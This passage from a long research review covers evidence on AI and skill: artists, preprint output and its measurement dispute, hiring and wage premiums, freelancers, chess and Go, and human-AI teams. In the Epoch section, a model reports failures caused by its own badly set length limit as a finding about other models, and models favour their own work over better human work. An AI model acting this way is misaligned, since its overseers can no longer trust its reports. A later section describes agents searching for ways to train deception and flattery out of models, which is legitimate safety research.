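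Core developers may have better judgement about what to delegate, or they may have more to lose if their project breaks. The two groups also worked on partly different projects, some of which may have had stricter rules. Cynthia and colleagues did not follow the code afterwards, so their data don't show whether the cautious developers produced better software.

### Artists who adopted image generators

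Zhou and Lee, in *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art* (2024), analysed over 4 million pictures by more than 50,000 users of a large art-sharing site. About 5,800 of them were known to have adopted image generators such as Midjourney. Their output rose by half in the month of adoption and was double its old level a month later, then settled at about 25% above it. The share of viewers who marked a picture as a favourite rose from 2% to 3% within six months, compared with artists who hadn't adopted AI.

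Zhou and Lee measured a picture's novelty by how much its subject and, separately, its visual style differed from those of other pictures. The average picture became less novel in both respects. The most novel subjects became somewhat more novel, but the most novel styles did not.

Making more pictures could by itself produce that rise in peak novelty. The average adopter went from about 15 pictures a month to about 30. By the formula in the draft-choosing example, the best of 15 random draws is expected to be 1.74 SD above average, and the best of 30 about 2.04 SD. An artist's most novel picture could therefore be 0.3 SD more novel even if AI did not make her more imaginative.

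Artists who chose more novel subjects after adopting AI tended to win more favourites, largely regardless of how original they had been before. Those with the most unusual visual styles before AI benefited most from new subjects, but they lost favour if they used AI to make their style even more unusual. Zhou told PsyPost that artists' baseline creative talents are key to success with the tool. The pattern for subjects only partly supports this, and all these links are correlations. Favourites were also spread more evenly among adopters than among other artists, a sign of levelling.

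Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025), in *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, followed 31,076 artists until December 2023. They represented each picture's subject as a point, drew the tightest boundary around all the points, like a rubber band around a set of pins, and counted the pictures on the boundary as frontier works. Before image generators arrived, the top tenth of the artists who would later adopt AI made nearly 35% of that group's frontier works. Their share rose after Midjourney's release in early 2022, then fell to about 23% by late 2023, as open-source tools spread and less prominent artists contributed more. Among similar artists who did not adopt AI, the top tenth made more than 30% of the group's frontier works throughout.

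At first, AI helped a few artists pull ahead, and later the rest caught up. Much of the leaders' advantage came from volume, since the top fifth made 4.4 times as many pictures as the others. There was no sign that artists working with AI had better ideas. Zhou and colleagues calculated that if adopters had made no more pictures than non-adopters, they would have contributed about 2% fewer frontier works than non-adopters instead of about 2% more.

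The researchers ranked artists by their frontier works over the whole period, including the months after they adopted AI. Artists who did especially well with AI were therefore likely to be in the top group, so the records cannot show whether they stood out before. The site mainly attracts hobbyists, and a frontier work is unusual but not necessarily good.

Older evidence comes from a market where clients pay for creative work. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that prices fell after generative AI arrived, while orders and total revenue rose. Creators who were already established received most of the benefit. Much of the new demand was for simple, inexpensive work, so these results are weak evidence of what happened to the best artists.

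### How a method can create a rise in output

Scientists post many papers online as preprints before other experts review them. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints from 2018 to June 2024. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT, and used the differences in wording to detect AI's help in later abstracts. They counted a researcher as an adopter from the first month the detector flagged one of that researcher's papers. After that, adopters posted 36% more preprints than similar non-adopters on arXiv, which covers mainly mathematics, physics and computer science. They posted 53% more on bioRxiv, which covers biology, and 60% more on SSRN, which covers social science and law.

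Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) showed in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* that this way of dating adoption produces a rise even if AI has no effect. Suppose a researcher posts two papers a month on average, with random variation and no trend. Suppose also that the detector is useless, so each paper has a 20% chance of being flagged whether or not AI wrote it.

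| Month | Average number of papers |
|---|---|
| Before the first flag | 1.6 |
| Of the first flag | 2.8 |
| Any later month | 2.0 |

A month with many papers is more likely to include a flagged one, so the first flag tends to fall in a busy month. The month before must contain no flagged papers, so it tends to be quiet. Kusumegi and colleagues used that earlier month as their baseline, which in this example would make output seem to rise by 25%, from 1.6 to 2.0, although nothing has changed. If papers arrive at random and each has probability *p* of being flagged, later output appears to be 1 ÷ (1 − *p*) times the baseline.

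Renault and colleagues then repeated the arXiv analysis with flags that had nothing to do with AI.

| What triggered the flag | Apparent later rise in output |
|---|---|
| The AI detector | 43% |
| The word "data", "paper" or "find" | 45% |
| Chance | 35% |
| The AI detector, on papers from before ChatGPT | 12% |

They do not conclude that AI has no effect, only that a rise of this kind is not evidence of one.

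Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues replied in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026), accepting that the problem is real but arguing that it is too small to explain their result. The false rise depends on how often the flag appears, so they set random flags to appear as often as the detector's, on about 15% of papers. The detector still gave a rise about 13% larger than the random flags did, or about 20% larger with a stricter definition of AI help. They also identified adopters from papers posted in 2023 and found that the same people's output rose by 17% to 25% between early 2022 and early 2024, depending on the definition. A similar test on data from before ChatGPT found no rise. A third comparison gave 7%, but its control group included future adopters, whose own later use of AI would tend to hide part of any effect.

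The reply makes it likely that people who took up AI did post more papers, but it supports a much smaller increase than the original 36%. Judging by the comparison with random flags, more than half of the 36% could come from the dating method, though Kusumegi and colleagues think random flags also pick up some of the real difference. Selection could also explain some of the increase, because someone with three nearly finished projects has good reason to start using AI to write them up and would have posted more papers anyway. Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the rise.

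The same problem affects the finding about who gained most. Researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions had rises of 43% to 89%, compared with 24% to 46% for those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. AI probably substitutes for fluency in English. But people who find English hard may also use AI for more of their papers, and the more papers the detector flags, the larger the false rise. If it flagged 10% of one group's papers and 25% of another's, the method would show rises of 11% and 33% even if AI had no effect on either group.

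A version of this error can affect studies of agents and artists that date adoption from the first piece of AI work. The artists in Zhou and Lee's study produced more in the month after adoption than in the month of adoption, which bad dating alone would not cause. In Quispe and Xu's study, the rise in the number of programming languages used was largest in the month of adoption, where the error is greatest. The effect remained when they excluded the language of each developer's first Claude commit, which removes part of the error.

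### More papers, and what they are worth

Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2026), in *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance*, studied peer-reviewed papers in economics, psychology and other social sciences. They identified AI users by a rise in words that became fashionable after ChatGPT's release, and matched them with similar researchers whose writing showed no such rise. AI users published 19% more than the others in 2023, 42% more in 2024 and 72% more in 2025. The typical prestige of the journals hardly changed, but each author's best-placed paper of the year appeared in a slightly more prestigious journal than before.

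The growth over three years is large, but the 72% is probably too high. A researcher who stopped publishing after 2022 could not show a rise in fashionable words, so the AI group probably contains fewer people who had retired, changed careers or run out of ideas. The estimates stayed above 50% under other definitions of an AI user, but any definition based on later papers has some of this problem.

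The gap was even larger between scientists who used AI as a research method, such as machine learning for analysing data, and those who didn't. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year and received nearly five times as many citations. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) reports that this analysis covered 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. The analysis also found that AI reduced the range of topics studied by 4.6% and scientists' engagement with one another by 22%, as research moved towards areas with plenty of data.

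The threefold gap is between different people, so it is weaker evidence of a benefit than a comparison of scientists with their own past. Scientists who use AI may have larger grants, better computers or more ambitious colleagues. The way users are counted can also widen the gap. If one AI paper is enough to make someone a user, and each paper has a 5% chance of involving AI, a scientist with two papers has a 10% chance of being counted as a user and one with twenty has a 64% chance. Most of the AI in these papers was not a chatbot or an agent, so the result is weak evidence about skill with those tools.

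The number of papers scientists publish is an awkward measure of who is best. Kusumegi and colleagues' original study found that papers with more complex language were more likely to reach a journal or conference if they were written without AI, but less likely to if they were written with its help. Editors who relied on polished writing to spot promising research would now be misled. Castellacci and colleagues warn that hiring committees may be unable to tell skilled researchers from skilled users of AI, and may end up choosing the latter. The people who use AI best would then rise to the top of a profession only because it had become worse at recognising good work.

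### The study that MIT disowned

For several months, one paper seemed to offer a direct measure of discovery by scientists of different ability, which all these records lack. In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted "Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation". It described an AI tool for designing new materials at an American company with more than 1,000 researchers. According to *A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the paper reported that the tool increased the number of materials discovered by 44% overall and productivity among the top tenth of scientists by 81%.

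This was what the draft-choosing example predicts. The paper became leading evidence that AI speeds up science and that the best scientists gain most. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* records that The Economist and The Wall Street Journal cited it, two leading MIT economists praised it, and the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service referred to it.

MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (May 2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research. It had carried out a confidential review after receiving allegations about the paper. MIT asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn and contacted the journal to which Toner-Rodgers had submitted it. He had by then left the university. Privacy rules prevented MIT from publishing the outcome of its review, so the statement does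 not explain what was wrong with the data. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists thanked in the paper, had raised concerns about it with the university. They said that nobody should rely on its findings in academic or public discussion. ArXiv later removed the paper, according to an editor's note on The Atlantic's podcast episode about the study, *The Scientist vs. the Machine* (2025).

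The paper's results, and any later argument that depends on them, should therefore be disregarded. Scientists may still gain unequally, but the available records cover papers rather than discoveries. In Filimonovic and colleagues' data, early-career researchers had the largest increases in output.

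## Wages, hiring and freelance work

If skill with AI distinguishes the best people in a profession, employers and clients should pay more for it, at least once they can recognise it. Reports on this question often fail to separate extra pay for AI skills from extra pay for seniority or education, even though AI can raise one of these while lowering another.

### Who gets the interview

*AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (Stephany, Teutloff and Leone, 2026) tested whether listing AI skills on a CV helps candidates get interviews. In August and September 2025, the researchers recruited 1,725 people with hiring experience, nearly all in Britain or the United States. Each person looked at 10 to 15 pairs of invented CVs and chose which candidate to interview, which gave 22,195 comparisons. The researchers randomly varied whether a candidate listed AI skills and whether a certificate backed them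 up. Listing AI skills raised the chance of an interview by about 8 to 15 percentage points.

The table covers candidates who were otherwise equally qualified. If recruiters had no preference, each would get the interview half the time.

| Job | Chance of an interview with AI skills listed | Recruiters with a negative view of AI skills |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | 60% to 71% | 22% |
| Office assistant | 55% to 60% | 25% |
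| Graphic designer | 50% to 62% | 44% |

Graphic designers who listed AI skills without a certificate gained almost nothing, but a certificate helped them about as much as it helped office assistants. AI skills also made up for some disadvantages, such as age. Recruiters chose a software engineer of about 60 over one of about 32 38% of the time when neither listed AI skills, and 44% to 50% of the time when the older one had an AI certificate from a company or university.

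Recruiters had no information about how well any candidate used AI, so the experiment measures the value of claiming AI skills on a CV. That value depended heavily on the recruiter's own use of AI. Recruiters who used it at least weekly picked the software engineer with AI skills nearly 75% of the time, while those who rarely used it showed almost no preference.

The effect is probably smaller in real hiring. When two CVs are nearly identical, a recruiter who cares only slightly about AI skills can use them to break the tie, but real applicants differ in many other ways. Firpo, Niemann and Danilov (2025), in *The Elusive Returns to AI Skills*, sent 1,185 applications to real British vacancies and found that advanced AI qualifications had no significant overall effect on interview invitations, though there were gains in engineering and marketing. They sent the applications in 2021, before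 ChatGPT, so employers may respond differently now.

### Pay for AI skills

Estimates of the extra pay for AI skills shrink as researchers compare more similar jobs. The consultancy PwC puts the extra pay at 62% for 2026, up from 25% in 2024, according to SUCCESS (2026). An Oxford team analysed more than 10 million British job adverts and found 23%, compared with 13% for a master's degree and 8% for a bachelor's, according to the World Economic Forum's *These 3 charts show how AI is affecting wages, job quality* (2026). But adverts that ask for AI skills are often for jobs building AI systems rather than using them.

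Koll, Li and Tavares (2026), in *New Skills, Higher Pay?*, compared American job adverts from the same employer for the same occupation in the same county and year. Adverts that asked for at least one new skill offered only 2% to 4% more pay than those that asked for none. The new skills included AI skills as well as others.

Job adverts can also exaggerate the premium because many give a pay range. Researchers usually take the midpoint, but most recruits may start near the bottom. Xiang (2026) found a premium of 26% to 44% for AI skills in adverts from Chinese listed companies, but only 1.1% among adverts with equally wide pay ranges. This correction may go too far, since better-paid jobs may have wider ranges anyway. A different correction left a premium of 17% to 18%.

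Job adverts can't show what a particular person earns. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) instead uses online career profiles collected by the data company Revelio. Workers who listed generative AI skills had starting pay about 8% to 9% higher than others entering the same occupation at the same firm in the same area and year. But Revelio estimates much of this pay from details such as job title and seniority, so some of the premium may only mean that people who list AI skills have better job titles.

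Selection could produce a premium of this size by itself. Suppose a firm has 50 strong analysts who earn $60,000 and 50 weaker ones who earn $50,000, and AI has no effect on anyone's pay. If 30 of the strong analysts and 10 of the weaker ones list AI skills, those who list them earn $57,500 on average and the rest about $53,300. The 8% gap arises entirely because the strong analysts were more likely to list AI skills.

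Azar and colleagues also found that starting pay fell where AI skills became more common. Where the share of workers listing them was 10 percentage points higher, starting pay was roughly 1.5% lower. Someone who lists AI skills can therefore earn more than a colleague in the same job who doesn't, even as pay for that job falls. This link between AI skills and lower pay is also a correlation, and people may learn AI because their occupation is in trouble.

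Many employers seem to treat AI skills as a requirement. CBS News reports that more than 60% of companies in a 2026 survey by the pay-data firm Payscale had changed their job adverts to ask for them. But 55% offered no extra pay or bonus for these skills, and only 14% offered higher base pay.

None of this evidence measures how well people use AI, because the best users and people who have taken a one-hour course can list the same skill on a profile. The premium for being exceptionally good with AI could be much larger than the measured one, or it could be zero.

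### Junior and senior workers

The evidence that AI has increased the advantage of senior people is stronger, though it is still disputed. The August 2026 update of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, uses American payroll records up to June 2026. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment had fallen by about 11% since November 2022 in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, and grown by about 10% in the others. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81), compared with 15% lower in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they lost more of them. Base pay hardly changed, though the records leave out bonuses and shares.

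The pattern is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Where they mostly use it to help with their own work, employment was flat or rising, especially among experienced workers.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the divergence. In their comparison of the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, the gap falls from 18 to 9 percentage points when they control for the share of workers with degrees. Something other than AI may have hurt graduates, or AI may be replacing what people learn at university. Their payroll sample may also exaggerate the problem. Between 2022 and 2024 it showed a gap of about 13 points, compared with 2 points in a large government survey.

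Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, compared firms instead of occupations. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations. In the May 2026 version, junior employment at the 10,433 adopters fell by about 9% relative to other firms within six quarters, mainly because they hired fewer people. Senior employment continued on its earlier path.

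The fall in junior hiring began in early 2023, when AI tools could replace little junior work. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over. If so, the decline reflects employers' expectations of AI more than its abilities at the time, and hiring could recover if those expectations were wrong.

Leigh (2026), in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, cites evidence against AI as the main cause. In Denmark, the firms that adopted chatbots did not drive the fall in early-career employment in exposed occupations, and entry-level employment in Australia has mostly held up. Other American research attributes the fall to working from home, which makes new recruits harder to train and supervise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested that explanation in their data, and accounting for remote work narrowed the gap only from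 18 points to 15. The Danish result is harder to reconcile with Hosseini and Lichtinger's, although the adopters they studied were unusually large firms that had deliberately invested in AI.

Azar and colleagues found that pay has also fallen most for juniors. They compared a job highly exposed to AI (at the 90th percentile) with one that was barely exposed (at the 10th). By 2026, starting pay in the exposed job had fallen relative to the other by 7.5% in junior positions and 3.2% in mid-level ones, with no clear change in senior ones. Juniors over 40 were affected too, so rank mattered more than age. These estimates cover only new positions in knowledge-intensive industries, which may be why Brynjolfsson and colleagues saw so little change in pay.

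Employers have also been changing what jobs involve. In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) examined 9.4 million American job adverts up to June 2025. They found that employers were advertising fewer jobs made up of tasks that AI could do, and were removing such tasks from the kinds of job they still advertised. A junior post in 2025 may therefore involve different work from a post with the same title in 2021.

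Juniors are losing ground even though many trials found that AI helped them most. AI can narrow the gap in performance while reducing demand for juniors. If AI lets each junior support agent answer 30% more questions and customers ask no more than before, for example, the firm needs 23% fewer agents. Seniority is only a rough guide to ability, so these studies don't show that the best people in either group gained most.

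### Pay for education

AI narrowed the gap between more and less educated people in the Argentine trial. In *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar effect on pay, using 5 million job adverts from 2018 to 2024. They averaged advertised pay and educational requirements within each neighbourhood and estimated its exposure to AI, meaning how much of the advertised work AI could do. After ChatGPT's release, advertised pay fell by about 14% for each additional standard deviation of exposure. Greater exposure was associated with higher pay in neighbourhoods where jobs required little education, but with lower pay in those where jobs required the most.

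He and colleagues call this a "high-skill trap", but their evidence that AI lowers the return to education is weak. The pattern by education comes from correlations over the whole period. When they tested whether the fall after ChatGPT was larger in more educated neighbourhoods, the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.178). Pay in the most exposed neighbourhoods had already peaked in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The size of the correlations is also hard to believe, since the same model implies that one standard deviation more education more than triples advertised pay.

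The study also compares neighbourhoods rather than individual people. Average pay in a neighbourhood can fall because its employers advertise more junior jobs, even if no graduate takes a pay cut.

Hosseini and Lichtinger found in American data that, at firms that adopted AI, employment fell most among juniors from middle-ranking universities and less among those from the most and least prestigious ones. Employers may still pay for the strongest academic record, or simply for the name of the university.

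### Freelancers after ChatGPT

Hiring changes faster on freelance websites than at ordinary employers, because clients hire for one job at a time. Demirci and colleagues found that within eight months of ChatGPT's release, adverts for writing and coding jobs that AI could easily do had fallen by 21% relative to adverts for jobs that needed more manual work. After image generators appeared, adverts for making images fell by 17%, according to *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026). The data covered 1.4 million adverts and ended in July 2023, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*, so they don't show the effect of AI agents.

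Hui and colleagues followed individual freelancers on Upwork, one of the largest freelance websites. They report in Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* that freelancers in occupations more exposed to AI got 2% fewer contracts and earned 5% less after generative AI tools came out. They also found significant losses of work and earnings among artists after image generators appeared, according to *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025).

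A strong reputation did not protect freelancers. *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work*, a press release from INFORMS, the journal's publisher, states that top performers suffered the steepest declines. But *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that the effects on high-quality workers were not always statistically significant, and *From Producing to Validating* (2026) calls the evidence that they were hit hardest "suggestive". The safer conclusion is that top performers did no better than other freelancers.

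Siddiq and Zhang (2026) studied 2.26 million Upwork contracts, according to UX Tigers. In fields where AI can do much of the work, clients now put less weight on freelancers' credentials, pitches and reputations and more on price, according to the UCLA Anderson Review. A polished pitch may count for less because anyone can have AI write one, but that would not explain why a good reputation also counts for less. The decline in the weight given to reputation suggests that clients expect AI to make the finished work more alike.

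Skilled freelancers did better in work that AI complements. The Complexity Science Hub's *How Is Generative AI Impacting the Freelance Job Market?* describes Teutloff and colleagues' analysis of more than 3 million job adverts from about a year before and after ChatGPT's release. Demand fell for writing and translation, especially for short jobs. In complementary fields such as machine-learning programming, demand rose for skilled freelancers and fell for novices. Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025) reports Upwork data that also show AI replacing simple, repetitive work while AI-related jobs grow, though Upwork has an interest in reassuring its freelancers.

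Expertise lost value in some freelance markets and gained it in others. A top-rated copywriter and a top-rated machine-learning engineer may both use AI very well, but clients can more easily do without the copywriter.

### When everyone produces more

People can produce more and earn less, even in a market that keeps growing. Suppose illustrators each draw 10 pictures a month and sell them for $100 apiece, earning $1,000. AI then lets a typical illustrator draw 20 pictures, and one who is exceptionally good with AI draw 30. Their earnings now depend on how far the price must fall for clients to buy all the extra pictures.

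| New price per picture | Typical illustrator (20 pictures) | Best AI user (30 pictures) |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| $71 | $1,420 | $2,130 |
| $50 | $1,000 | $1,500 |
| $25 | $500 | $750 |

The best AI user always earns 50% more than her typical rival, but at $25 a picture she earns a quarter less than she did before AI. Skill with AI can therefore determine who earns the most in a profession even as everyone in it earns less. She would lose more money by giving up AI, because drawing 10 pictures at the new price would earn her only $250. *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, based on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, describes a similar "adoption bind" among people who rely on tools that clients can use instead of hiring them.

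In the creative market Zhang and colleagues studied, prices fell but total revenue rose, as in the $71 row. The writers on Upwork lost income, perhaps because clients wanted little more writing than before or began doing it themselves. Clients gain from lower prices. The best illustrators could still become much richer through Rosen's superstar effect.

Employers own what their employees produce, so a worker usually needs a credible offer from elsewhere to claim a share of the gains from AI. Workplace Insight's *Meh. Generative AI in the workplace is delivering modest returns* reports Humlum and Vestergaard's finding that chatbots had brought Danish workers modest productivity gains and almost no increase in pay. Outside offers may also be getting scarcer. Azar and colleagues found that in occupations highly exposed to AI, the rate at which people moved straight to another job fell by 2.8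 percentage points relative to barely exposed ones, more than a quarter of its earlier level.

The owners of AI systems may also take part of the gain. Leigh warns that if most firms depend on a few AI providers, those providers could act like toll roads and charge everyone who needs them. Wages could then become more equal while total incomes became less equal, because more income would go to shareholders. If several providers sell equally good models, competition will limit what they can charge, and more of the gain will stay with the firms that use AI or reach their customers through lower prices.

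## Expert with AI against AI alone

Clients and employers have reason to pay for skill with AI only as long as people who have it add something to what AI produces alone. Few of the trials in earlier sections also scored the AI alone. In those that did, the AI sometimes beat the experts, as GPT-4o beat professional artists in Eisenmann and colleagues' creative task. The longest record of such comparisons comes from chess.

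### Freestyle chess

IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, in 1997. Eight years later, the website Playchess held a tournament in freestyle chess, the mixed human and computer game that Cowen took as his model. Grandmasters with strong computers took part, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three computers at once. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) argued that they won because of their skill in directing their programs to examine positions deeply. He concluded that weak players using computers with a good process could beat both a powerful computer alone and strong players using computers with a worse process.

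This result is what we would expect if skill with AI were separate from solo skill. A single tournament is weak evidence, because an outsider can win one by luck. Cowen's *Average Is Over* adds some support by describing Anson Williams, an engineer who was among the most successful freestyle players although he was not a chess master.

The human contribution later faded. In a 2014 freestyle event, teams with human members won 53 games and chess programs playing alone won 42, according to Kevin Kelly in Wired. In a similar tournament in 2017, a chess program finished first. These events were small and the entrants had unequal hardware, so the timing of the change is only approximate.

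In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and may consult engines. Nearly all games in recent world championship finals have ended in draws. A player who copies a good engine's moves will rarely lose. People may still find a slightly better move than the engine now and then, but because of this ceiling effect, it hardly ever changes the result.

For well over a decade, computers could beat the best human chess players but still played better with human help. Programmers or radiologists may be in a similar period now, but chess is a poor guide to how long it will last. AI is improving much faster than chess engines did, which would shorten the period. However, a chess engine has all the relevant information on the board, while an expert may know things about a client or a patient that nobody has told the AI, which would lengthen it.

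### Learning from a stronger machine

People can also learn from a machine whose play they can't improve. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) studied the spread of early chess computers, which reached different players at different times. Access to the computers improved people's play, mainly by making up for a shortage of human training partners. But players who trained with them did not learn to exploit typically human mistakes.

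In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a Go program to grade 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. Professionals' moves improved after superhuman programs appeared. They also tried new moves more often, and those moves were better than earlier new moves.

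In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) examined about 750,000 moves by professional Go players before and after a strong Go program became publicly available. Players of all levels improved, but weaker professionals gained more than stronger ones, and younger players more than older ones. The gains were largest early in the game, perhaps because players memorised some of the program's openings, which they can study at home, while later positions seldom repeat.

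Go professionals all got the programs at about the same time, so these comparisons can't rule out other causes. Still, the results are more encouraging than those of the trials in which people learned little from using AI. One likely reason for the difference is that Go professionals must play tournaments without AI, so they gain nothing by using it as a substitute for their own thinking.

Chess and Go players compete against other humans, and tournaments ban computer help, so unaided skill still decides who is best. These rules also protect the players' jobs. Most professions have no such ban. A firm that needs a contract translated can buy a machine translation if it is better or cheaper. The survival of professional chess is therefore not evidence that expert translators will remain in demand.

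### When people and AI answer together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the broadest comparison outside games. It is a meta-analysis that pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The differences below are in standard deviations.

| Result for people working with AI | Average difference |
|---|---|
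| Compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| Compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, in decision tasks | −0.27 |
| The same, in creative tasks | +0.19 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

In the experiments, AI usually helped people, but on average people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with an AI's help, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time. They would have scored 73% by accepting every AI verdict, but they overruled the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong.

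In the other experiment, people identified birds in photographs. People alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 90%. If the errors people made were unrelated to the AI's, at least one of the two had the right answer in about 95% of cases (1 − 0.19 × 0.27), so people must have been good at telling which answer to trust. People seem to find Cowen's "knowing when to defer" easier when they have more expertise in the subject than the AI has.

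As AI improves, more tasks should resemble the hotel reviews, and experts who only accept or reject its answers will more often make those answers worse. This is an inference from comparing different experiments, since Vaccaro and colleagues didn't test the same people with weaker and stronger AI. Many of the experiments also tested ordinary volunteers, who may be worse than experts at spotting an AI's errors.

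The better result in creative tasks is less certain. Only 34 of the 370 results came from these tasks, and their average gain could be due to chance, although chance is unlikely to explain the difference between creative and decision tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that in creative work a person can supply the ideas and leave routine parts to the AI. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI answered the same question, so the person could contribute only by disagreeing.

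Later experiments with chatbots fit the pattern. In Riedl and Weidmann's quiz, Llama was weaker than the people, and people using it did better than either did alone. Doctors did not improve on a chatbot that was stronger than they were. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) had 50 American doctors diagnose patients from written case descriptions. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4, 74% for doctors with their usual resources, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. The researchers wrote careful prompts for GPT-4 when it worked alone, while the doctors had no training in using it, so better use of the tool might have closed much of the gap. The test also left out a large part of a doctor's skill, because someone had already examined the patients and written down what mattered.

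### A research institute tests its own jobs

Short questions leave out most of what professionals do. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, has tried to automate its own work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders held the models to the same standards as employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

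The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at those that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a tight limit on the length of other models' answers that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about those models' abilities. An experienced researcher would probably have suspected the set-up first, and someone reading only the finished report might never have known that the limit was to blame.

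*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published in November, reported on newer models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though they score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. None of the six models met the staff standard on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by humans. In the draft-choosing example, a poor judge catches up with an expert once AI can choose for her, but the models Epoch tested would have been biased towards their own drafts.

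Epoch's selection of tasks makes the models look worse than they are. Hong and colleagues dropped a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch drops each task once AI can do it, the remaining tasks will always be ones AI fails, even as employees do less of the work themselves. Because Epoch tested AI without human help, the results show that somebody still has to check and repair its work, but they don't show how much better the best employees are at this than their colleagues.

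Checking AI output may also be getting harder. Mollick (2026) argues in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the newest models still fall well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but no longer because of simple errors or invented facts. He finds the remaining weaknesses harder to describe. If so, general advice about when to distrust AI will be less useful than knowing the subject well.

### Twenty-eight researchers against an automated search

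AI does much better when a computer can score every attempt. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an AI safety experiment in which agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train small AI models out of ten faults, such as deception and flattery. Five agents worked on each fault at the same time and could build on one another's results. They trained a model with each method for about half an hour, and a separate program scored the model on several tests.

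The agents competed against 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had published on at least one of the faults. The researchers had up to eight hours each and proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, while the researchers closed 20%.

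Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 methods per fault, while the researchers proposed about four. By the formula in the draft-choosing example, the best of 150 random draws should be about 1.6 SD above the best of four, even if humans and agents have equally good ideas. The scoring also put untested ideas at a disadvantage, because a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve just one of the tests for a fault, however well it did on the others. On three of the seven faults, no human proposal both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities.

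The same experiment contains a better test of whether experts add anything. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs by giving the agent one researcher's idea to test and improve, and compared them with 30 runs in which the agent chose its own direction. Both sets did about equally well. For this kind of problem, an expert's opening idea seems to be of little help to an agent that can read the literature and test many methods of its own.

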